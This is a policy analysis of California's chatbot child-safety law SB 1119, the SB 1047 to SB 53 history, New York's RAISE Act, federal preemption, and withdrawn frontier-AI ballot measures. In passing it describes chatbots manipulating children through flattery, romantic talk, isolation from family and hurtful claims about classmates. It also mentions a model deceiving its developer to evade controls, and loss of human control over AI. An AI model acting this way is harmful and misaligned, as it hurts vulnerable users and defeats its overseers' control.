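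| Time limits | Parents can set them | One hour per conversation and two per day, by default | One hour per session and two per day, by default |
| Independent audits | Yearly, once the Attorney General has written rules | Yearly, once the Attorney General has written rules | By 2029, then every two years |
| Highest penalties | $1,000 per violation; $10,000 if willful or for false information | $5,000 per child if negligent; $15,000 if intentional | Same as in July |
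| Later amendment | Two-thirds of each house, to further the measure's purposes | Simple majority | Simple majority |

The critics were right that the initiative defined harm narrowly. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly tells a 14-year-old that his classmates dislike him, and he becomes severely depressed but does not hurt himself. The initiative would not have required the company to assess or reduce that risk, because it defined "severe harm" as physical injury. SB 1119 does require this, because it counts severe and foreseeable emotional harm.

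The initiative did address some emotional manipulation through separate rules. For example, companies would have had to take reasonable measures against responses designed to isolate children from their families. But its rule on romantic role-play applied only if the conversation was sexually explicit, told the child to do something sexual, or materially interfered with real relationships. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against a chatbot expressing any romantic interest in a child. It also covers excessive flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

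However, the initiative covered more products. It applied to most publicly available AI systems that mainly simulate conversation, while SB 1119 applies to companion chatbots. The Assembly committee thought general systems such as ChatGPT could be companion chatbots, but a company might still argue that its product is only a productivity tool.

Families can sue under SB 1119 if a violation of the main safeguards harms a child. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. They can't sue over violations of the rules on audits or on selling and sharing personal data. They can sue over advertising only if the company failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful ads within the chat. The final text dropped the July version's express mention of punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and can far exceed a family's losses.

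Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation could recover at least $1,000. The initiative would have kept this advantage for families under SB 243's existing duties and left enforcement of the new duties to the Attorney General. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special duties toward minors and replaces them with stricter ones, but families who sue over these must prove their actual losses.

The repeal also appears to leave a six-month gap. It has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new protections begin on July 1. Between those dates, companies would have no duty under either law to give minors the three-hour reminders. This looks like the kind of drafting mistake that filled AB 375, though legislators had seven months to work on SB 1119.

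The final law is weaker than the initiative on parental alerts. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. Under the statute, a company can instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line without telling the parents. It must notify them, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which could help a family in court.

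There are good reasons for the choice, since some children would stop confiding in a chatbot, or would be in danger at home, if it reported them to their parents. To address this, the initiative let companies withhold an alert that was not in the child's best interest. Either way, a parent who has linked accounts and expects a warning may not get one.

The initiative would have given parents tools to restrict use, but a child whose parents did nothing would have had no time limit. Under SB 1119, every child starts with a limit of two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change it. Push notifications are also off by default, as is the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule has some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Companies that cannot determine a user's age will have to apply the children's protections to that user. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen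 and Leong (2026) describe the choice as determining every user's age or protecting everyone as a minor.

The audit requirements, however, became weaker. The initiative would have required annual audits, with full reports to the Attorney General. SB 1119 requires audits every two years, and companies send only a summary unless the Attorney General has cause to ask for the full report. It also exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. But the initiative's audits could not have started until 180 days after the Attorney General adopted regulations, and it set no deadline for doing so. SB 1119 sets the first audit for existing chatbots at January 1, 2029. Given the trouble over California's plastics rules, that fixed date may be worth more than an earlier one that depends on an agency.

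Penalties are higher under SB 1119 than under the initiative. A company that carelessly fails to apply its safeguards to 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million under SB 1119. The initiative set a limit of $1,000 per violation but did not define a violation, so the same company might have owed $10 million if a court counted each child separately, or $1,000 if it counted the whole failure once. Local prosecutors can also seek penalties under SB 1119 and keep the money for their offices, which gives them a reason to bring cases that the Attorney General has no time for.

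### Who could have changed the initiative

Bennett thought the two-thirds rule would make it difficult, if not impossible, to strengthen the initiative later. If the technology created new dangers, he said, "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two."

The sponsors wanted a law they could describe as strong, and they wanted OpenAI to support it rather than oppose it. A two-thirds rule would also appeal to a children's group that had just lost a bill to industry lobbying, because it makes a law harder to weaken.

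Common Sense Media's first measure shows that the group had not thought a two-thirds rule essential. The merged initiative also had a purpose test like Proposition 24's, which alone would have guarded against weaker rules. The two-thirds rule therefore mostly made it harder to pass changes that would have helped children.

SB 1119 passed with far more than two-thirds of each house, so the rule might not have stopped it. But legislators cast those votes after OpenAI had endorsed the bill. A company opposing an amendment would have needed to persuade only a third of one house to block it, and could have used that power to demand concessions.

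Bennett's warning was too broad in one respect. The California Supreme Court held in the medical marijuana case that a law on a related but distinct subject does not amend an initiative, so legislators could probably have regulated AI toys by majority vote. But letting families sue over the initiative's new duties would have required a two-thirds vote, because the initiative gave the Attorney General "exclusive authority" to enforce them, a concession OpenAI had won in January.

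### Why the outcome differed from 2018

In 2018 the initiative was stricter than anything the legislature had been willing to pass, so the threat of a vote pushed legislators toward stronger privacy rules. In 2025 they had already passed AB 1064, which was stricter in important ways than the merged initiative, and only the governor's veto kept it from becoming law. The threat of an initiative weaker than legislators wanted could hardly push them to go further. If anything, they had reason to act before voters locked in a weaker law.

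The order of the bargaining also mattered. Mactaggart made his concessions to get a statute, so the legislature passed the compromise, but Steyer made his to OpenAI before the legislature had started work. Once the initiative was gone, legislators could restore some of what he had given up, and they gave families back a limited right to sue over the new rules.

They also had seven months of hearings and negotiations instead of a week before a deadline. In that time, children's groups could ask for stronger provisions and companies could ask for weaker ones. The private right of action, one of the hardest points in 2018, was still among the last to change.

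The initiative may have helped the bill by giving legislators a draft to work from and by publicly committing OpenAI to audits, age checks and parental controls. OpenAI would have found it awkward to attack a bill for including rules it had just called a model for other states. In its August letter, OpenAI presented SB 1119 as building on the company's own "leadership" on the initiative.

It is much harder to say whether the threat of a vote produced the law. Newsom had promised to work on a new bill before anyone filed an initiative, and lawsuits and publicity over teenagers' deaths kept pressure on legislators after the campaign ended. The bill passed more than four months after the threat had effectively expired. The initiative may have led OpenAI to negotiate sooner, but a law of some kind would probably have passed without it.

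Common Sense Media also got less than it originally wanted. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop harmful conversations, while AB 1064 would have kept minors away from any chatbot capable of them. Steyer's first initiative would have set fixed damages, but the law sets none for the new duties.

The law also has no protection from later amendment, so a majority of each house and the next governor can change it. Most of its duties do not start until July 2027, which gives companies time to ask for changes before they have to comply. In its letter of support, OpenAI wrote that working together on implementation would provide "opportunities to improve key provisions".

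## How frontier AI safety laws have been negotiated and changed so far

Neither of the two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, began with a ballot measure, whereas the legislators who wrote California's chatbot law could borrow from an abandoned initiative. New York's voters cannot propose ballot measures. In both states, the legislature first passed a stricter bill than the governor would accept.

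### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, an amount only the largest developers were likely to reach. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and take reasonable measures against "critical harm", meaning catastrophes. They would also have had to assess each model before release and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance.

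The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. On August 15, in response to industry advice, Wiener removed a penalty for perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, according to Bustamante, who followed the bill for the European Audiovisual Observatory. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would oversee the law instead, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explains. The Assembly then passed the bill 48–16. Despite the concessions, opposition grew in the Senate, which approved the changes 30–9.

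Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable."

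Legislators can override a veto with two-thirds of each house. SB 1047 had enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. California legislators have not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published its report in June 2025.

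The report most strongly emphasized getting companies to disclose information. It cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it, and recommended that AI developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks. It also supported incident reporting, independent evaluation, and protection for whistleblowers who reveal dangerous but legal conduct.

Wiener wrote these ideas into SB 53. The version the Assembly privacy committee approved 10–0 that summer still had some strong provisions. It required independent audits starting in 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered.

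All three were gone by September 5. Committee staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. In July, the Assembly committee's analysis had described SB 53 as "narrower than its predecessor" and "light-touch". The September analysis changed this to "much narrower" and "very light-touch". The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

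| Term | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable measures against critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety protocol | Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Company size for the full duties | No revenue test; training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
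| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost; 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies | Court orders; damages, including punitive damages | Not a main part of the bill | None specified for the safety duties |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Who updates its scope | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | The legislature |

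SB 53 removed what companies disliked most about SB 1047, liability for how dangerous a model was. If a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model that then helped someone cause a disaster, it could have owed up to $20 million under SB 1047 for a first offense and $60 million for a repeat, plus any damages. SB 53 has no penalty for the disaster itself, but it allows fines of up to $1 million for each failure to publish a required document, report an incident, tell the truth about catastrophic risk, or follow the company's own framework. For the smallest company subject to these fines, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

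SB 53 can penalize a company before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 1047's largest penalties depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The company also writes the framework it has to follow. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the final text, which lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it guards unreleased models, but sets no standard for any of them. A company that promises outside testing before every release and then skips it has broken the law, but if it deletes the promise first, it only has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a safety policy unnoticed, but the law leaves any punishment for a disclosed change to public opinion.

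Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. It also argued that, without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. This seems to be the best argument for the law, because requiring what companies already do could change little unless they are likely to start doing less.

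The September amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if the theft results in death or injury, or if a catastrophe follows. Even if no harm occurs, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, provided the behavior occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

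Whistleblowers did better, because an employee who works on safety risks can sue a developer for retaliation. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Contractors, including the outside testers companies hire to look for dangers, lost this protection in September.

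Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. SB 53 addresses part of this because it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but any penalty under it would be subject to the $1 million limit.

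### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. Like SB 1047, the bill would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not have to decide quickly, because a New York governor can wait until late in the year before asking the legislature to send over a bill, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. She can also negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she agrees to sign a bill and legislative leaders agree to pass a second one changing it. Hochul has done this with roughly one bill in seven, more often than any predecessor.

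By December, Governor Kathy Hochul had sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). City & State (2025) described a stalemate in which she treated the draft as her best offer and legislators felt unable to accept it. They eventually won some changes, and she signed the original bill that month on the understanding that they would rewrite it.

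In her approval message, Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Legislators introduced the second bill in early January. The Senate passed it 58–1 on January 28, 2026, and the Assembly followed on March 11 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). Hochul signed it on March 27.

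| Term | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Test of a developer's size | Spending on computing power | Revenue | Revenue |
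| Who receives reports | Existing state officials | A new state office | Office of Emergency Services |

The legislators' main successes were the 72-hour deadline and the new office. The deadline could matter a great deal if an AI system is already causing damage, because officials could otherwise go another 12 days without being told. California's 24-hour rule covers only imminent danger of death or serious injury, so it would not apply to an attack that threatened only financial losses, even if they ran to billions of dollars.

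The final law does not require independent audits or give whistleblowers special protection. According to MultiState, earlier drafts included both provisions, so legislators may have given them up before Hochul became involved.

Hochul also accepted a point that CalChamber and two technology trade groups had raised about California's SB 53, which they said took too little account of other companies modifying a developer's model. Under her agreement, a developer reporting an incident with a modified model can explain the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

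Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Three months after Wiener made his concessions in September, Hochul used them as her opening offer in New York, and legislators there had to negotiate for stricter terms. SB 53's supporters may not have welcomed this use of the bill. The law firm Cooley titled its account of the result *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

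### How governors used the veto

In both states the governor held most of the leverage, because there would have been no law without a signature. Companies had failed to win a majority in either legislature, but they only needed to persuade the governor.

The two governors used their power differently. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but there is no public record of him demanding the September cuts to SB 53. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, so he had good reason to remove anything that might provoke another. Newsom's stated objections in 2024 don't explain those cuts well. SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its fullest duties apply only to the richest developers, so it too misses small but dangerous models. CalChamber made this complaint in September 2025, citing the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Newsom still signed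 the bill, which by then had no ban on dangerous releases, no audits and little liability. Stronger provisions on those points had probably been the greater obstacle.

Hochul's position was stronger in principle, because she could rewrite the bill as well as reject it. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, and the state currently has no law, which counts as 0. The legislature wants a law at 80 and the governor wants one at 25. A governor who can only sign or veto should accept anything up to 50, since 50 and 0 are equally far from 25. A governor who can make a counteroffer can propose 25, and the legislature should accept it if the alternative is no law.

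New York's law is slightly stricter than California's on reporting and penalties, although on that reasoning it should have been weaker. New York's legislators could refuse Governor Hochul's terms and leave her to veto a popular bill in public, and for a while they seem to have been ready to do so. California's legislators did not exchange offers with Governor Newsom after passing their bill. They had to guess beforehand what he would sign, and were cautious after 2024.

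California legislators also had some leverage, enough to get a law but not to get audits into it. A second veto would have embarrassed Newsom, who had written that "safety protocols must be adopted". His own experts had endorsed disclosure, and a leading developer supported the bill.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left the companies with no new rules. If a similar initiative had qualified for the November ballot, a veto would have left the question to the voters, and the companies might have pressed him to sign a compromise instead. CalChamber's members were in roughly this position in 2018.

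New York's procedure also addresses the problem of trust that arose in California's privacy deal. Hochul first signed a bill she disliked in return for legislators' promise to pass a second bill weakening it. They could have kept the stronger law by refusing to pass the second bill, but they passed it with one dissenting vote in the Senate. Breaking the promise would have been difficult because they would need her signature on hundreds of other bills the following year. Mactaggart and Ross had no comparable leverage over California's legislature once they withdrew their initiative.

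### How SB 53 can be changed

SB 53 is an ordinary statute that does not require amendments to further its purpose, so a bill to restore the audits or one to abolish incident reports would need the same simple majority.

The veto makes it hard to strengthen or weaken the law without the governor's consent. This protects SB 53 for as long as the governor supports it. But supporters who want to recover what they lost in September 2025 still face the veto, and the law's opponents may one day have a more sympathetic governor.

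The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register, already lists the reports due through 2030.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training starts whether the law will apply. It must also consider federal and international thresholds, and follow a federal definition where this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

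The procedure is weakest at the next step, when the department's recommendations go to the legislature, which can ignore them. Under SB 1047, a board could have updated the law's scope by regulation, and under an earlier version of SB 53, the Attorney General could have. Now each update has to get through committees, both houses and the governor, and companies can lobby against it at every stage.

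Outdated definitions could cause problems quite soon. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer that finds a more efficient method and reaches the same abilities with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under the law's main provisions, however dangerous its model is. Committee staff expected this problem, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day need additional legislation. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will also exceed the fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer among the most advanced.

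In 2026 the department had not yet issued its first report, so this procedure had not led to any change in the definitions. A proposed initiative that never qualified would have added a regulator, a state AI Safety Commission. The year's most serious attempts to replace state rules on frontier AI came from Congress.

### Federal preemption as of December 2026

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

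President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Some states could also lose federal broadband money under the order. It called for a proposed federal law that would displace state rules except those on child safety, so the chatbot law is probably at less risk than SB 53.

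The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws. It is right about the executive order, which instructs federal officials and does not repeal any California law. Its claim about agencies is too broad as a general rule, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the power to issue it. But Congress has passed no general AI law that clearly gives an agency that power.

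Court rulings could also change these laws. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, from October 2026, treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case for that question. Colorado's law deals with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it would not necessarily determine whether SB 53 stands. The ruling would matter more for frontier developers if it limited a state's power to make companies publish information about their own risks, since that is most of what SB 53 does.

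On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). SB 53 and the RAISE Act almost certainly fit that description.

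In exchange, the draft required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and called for auditors to examine companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California's legislators had given up audits entirely, so on this point the federal draft was stricter than the state law it would have suspended. Even so, House Democrats rejected it within hours, labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The consumer groups had particular reason to worry, because states would lose powers for three years in return for rules about a different set of risks.

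A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced it with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and that Trahan cosponsored it. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want to avoid regulations that differ from state to state.

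Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the elections won't end the state patchwork but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill that only blocks state laws now looks unlikely to pass, since Democratic leaders can keep it from reaching a vote. But Trump can veto a strong federal law that leaves states free to add to it, and Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The bargain most likely to succeed would be some version of Obernolte and Trahan's, with national safety duties in return for limits on what states can do. Whether California gained or lost would depend on how the national duties compared with SB 53's, and a fairly modest federal law could match SB 53's.

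California legislators wrote SB 53 with federal action in mind. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services can also accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of California's if the federal requirements are at least as strict and are intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this option would report to the federal government, and failing to meet the federal standard would violate California law.

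An initiative statute would be just as exposed to federal preemption as one passed by the legislature. If voters had approved SB 53 word for word, with a clause requiring seven-eighths of each house to amend it, Congress could still override it by an ordinary vote. Proposition 24 lets legislators respond if federal law preempts part of it, but without a similar provision, they might need a supermajority or another statewide vote to fit what remained of a frontier AI initiative to the new federal rules.

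## The frontier AI initiatives that never became a threat

Three of the five AI initiatives filed for California's 2026 ballot dealt with the companies that build advanced AI, not with children's use of chatbots. The most ambitious came from Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat chartering business in the East Bay and had never run a political campaign. His measure would have given the state far more power over frontier developers than SB 53 does, including the power to delay new models. He withdrew it without getting anything in return, 22 days after the state let him start collecting signatures.

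### Oldham's AI Safety Commission

Oldham filed initiative 25-0034 on December 1, 2025 and amended it on January 5, the last day the law allowed. In the final text, *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), Oldham argued that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, as polluters do. The text listed five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control over AI, manipulation of elections and public debate, and concentration of power. Each company would have needed a "protection plan" showing how it would prevent, reduce or compensate for all five.

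The measure covered companies with their main frontier research site, or at least 100 frontier AI staff, in California. They also had to meet two of six tests of size, such as a valuation above $10 billion, and control a system above a capability threshold that a new AI Safety Commission would set. Until the commission did so, a system would meet the threshold if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, or if it could pass licensing exams in three of five professions or work alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours. The exam and 48-hour tests could have covered a powerful model trained with less computing power, which SB 53's fixed threshold misses.

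The governor would have appointed three of the seven commissioners, the Attorney General two, and the Senate Rules Committee and Assembly Speaker one each. Every year the commission would have certified the companies whose practices matched the best that any comparable company had shown to be feasible. A certified company could have expanded its AI's capabilities after 14 days' notice. An uncertified one would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have ordered it to wait up to 180 days.

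The interim definition of a "capability expansion" was very broad. It included letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check, adding five million California users within six months, and enabling any kind of self-improvement. It also included any training run above 10²⁶ operations, so a company whose best model had used ten times that much would have had to give notice even of runs much smaller than that model's. Another trigger was a 20 percent gain on one of several standard tests, which a model already scoring 90 percent could not achieve.

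The commission's power to delay was much narrower, and it could never delay the whole industry. Before delaying a company, it had to find that the company's plan was inadequate, that the gap created a material risk, that a certified competitor had shown how to do better, and that the delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of better-protected competitors.

If one company had outside experts test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, and another did not, the commission could have delayed the second until it did the same. If neither ran such tests, the commission could not have delayed either for that reason, however dangerous their models were. The rule rewarded companies for adopting safeguards first, because the commission could then delay their rivals, but it did little about dangers that no company had yet addressed.

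Emergency orders would have filled part of this gap. The commission could have stopped any covered company immediately if it had substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophe or an imminent loss of human control. An order would have lapsed after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing, and the commission could then have extended it for up to 60 days. CalMatters overstated this power when it reported that the commission could slow or stop development if its members merely suspected a catastrophic risk.

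The commission could also have written regulations requiring advance approval for "high-risk" expansions. Companies would probably have argued that this conflicted with the ban on delaying the whole industry, and a court would have had to decide.

A company that defied a delay order or an emergency order could have owed up to 20 percent of its revenue from California for the period of the violation. If it earned $4 billion a year from California and defied an order for six months, the maximum penalty would have been $400 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Executives who knowingly allowed violations could have owed up to $1 million for each one.

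The measure would also have made it a felony, punishable by two to six years in prison, to defy an emergency order in a way that created a substantial risk of catastrophe, to knowingly lie to the commission about an AI's capabilities or safety mechanisms, or to destroy evidence the commission had asked a company to keep. Defying an ordinary delay order would not have been a crime. Residents, employees and public-interest groups could have sued to stop ongoing violations after giving 30 days' notice, but not for damages.

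According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the commission would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the companies would have paid most of that through fees and penalties.

The measure's main weakness against catastrophic risks was its geographic limits. Companies could have complied by adding safeguards only for users in California, which would not have stopped someone in Nevada from using the same model to design a pathogen that spreads to California. The commission also could rarely have demanded changes to training done outside the state. Oldham probably needed these limits to reduce the risk that a court would strike the measure down for regulating other states.

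### The measures on nonprofits and public benefit corporations

On the same day, Oldham filed a second measure for AI companies organized as nonprofits or as public benefit corporations, which commit to a public purpose alongside profit. These companies would have needed approval from a different commission before substantially expanding their AI's capabilities, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. This requirement was stricter than the notice required by his first measure, but it applied to fewer companies.

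Poornima Ramarao filed the third measure with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Her son, Suchir Balaji, was a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024. The measure covered research charities that became for-profit companies or transferred significant assets to other organizations. It would have let a new state board reverse conversions dating back to January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*.

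OpenAI was the obvious target. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) recounts that the company restructured in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which put it on a path to selling shares to the public. Ramarao's initiative could have reopened that agreement. The initiative dealt with who controls an AI company and its assets, which may affect safety, but it set no test for whether a model was safe to release.

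Ramarao had a law firm but apparently no major donor. Ballotpedia reported that her campaign's website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin and Jeff Bezos for money. The measure did not reach the ballot.

### OpenAI's complaint and Oldham's withdrawal

Oldham's filings puzzled people who worked on AI policy, because nobody knew who he was. OpenAI looked into his background and complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces campaign finance and lobbying law. The company asked the agency to investigate his connections to the technology industry, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarized Oldham's interview with Politico.

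Oldham's stepsister is a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother is a friend and past backer of Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI also questioned whether Oldham had links to CANI, because Ramarao had filed her initiative on the same day as his.

Oldham denied coordinating with any of them. He said that he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier, that he had met Ravine a few times a decade earlier, and that he had never heard of CANI. He said he had written both measures himself, with chatbots helping on the legal details. Anthropic said it had no connection to the measures and opposed them.

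The family ties are real, but they do not show that anyone paid or directed Oldham. The suspicion was understandable, since a company confident of being certified might have liked a rule that delayed its rivals. But Anthropic would also have faced the new fees, penalties and felonies. OpenAI had previously filed a complaint with the same agency against CANI, alleging lobbying violations and hidden ties to Musk, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

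Sources give slightly different dates for the withdrawal. SFist puts it on a Tuesday, apparently February 24. The state's notice to county officials, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* (Hackeling, 2026), is dated Thursday, February 26, and Ballotpedia gives the same date. Oldham probably sent his letter on the Tuesday, and the state announced the withdrawal two days later.

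Oldham said he withdrew "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI." The complaint is the only pressure SFist describes in detail. Oldham also told Politico that he never meant to run a serious campaign and only wanted to raise awareness.

By then he had nothing to trade. The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) lists August 3 as his deadline for submitting signatures, which was too late for the November ballot. To have a comfortable margin by the recommended date of April 17, he needed to start immediately and collect more than 8,300 valid signatures a day. He had no organization to collect them and no money to hire one. Many advocates dismissed his proposals, and no sizable group joined him.

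Legislators had no reason to offer Oldham a bill, and companies had no reason to ask them to. In 2018 technology companies had to plan for an expensive autumn campaign, but OpenAI could respond to Oldham with a complaint and some research into his family.

His 28-page text also shows how much cheaper drafting has become. Legislators used to be able to take a long, detailed initiative as a sign that its sponsor had paid for lawyers and might pay for a campaign too. If one person with a chatbot can write one, they will look for other evidence that a sponsor is serious, such as money in the bank.

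### Whether voters want frontier safety rules

A credible sponsor would need voters who want stricter rules than legislators are willing to pass. There are signs of such demand, but most concern other AI issues. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that nearly every US ballot measure on data centers decided by early November favored tighter limits.

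But someone who votes against a data center because of her electricity bill may have no opinion about a commission that regulates new models. Common Sense Media cited more direct polling for its chatbot initiative, but that polling concerned children's safety. There seems to be no comparable public poll on whether Californians think the state should be able to delay a dangerous AI model. A sponsor would need to commission one and test how support held up once voters heard that the law might drive jobs out of the state.

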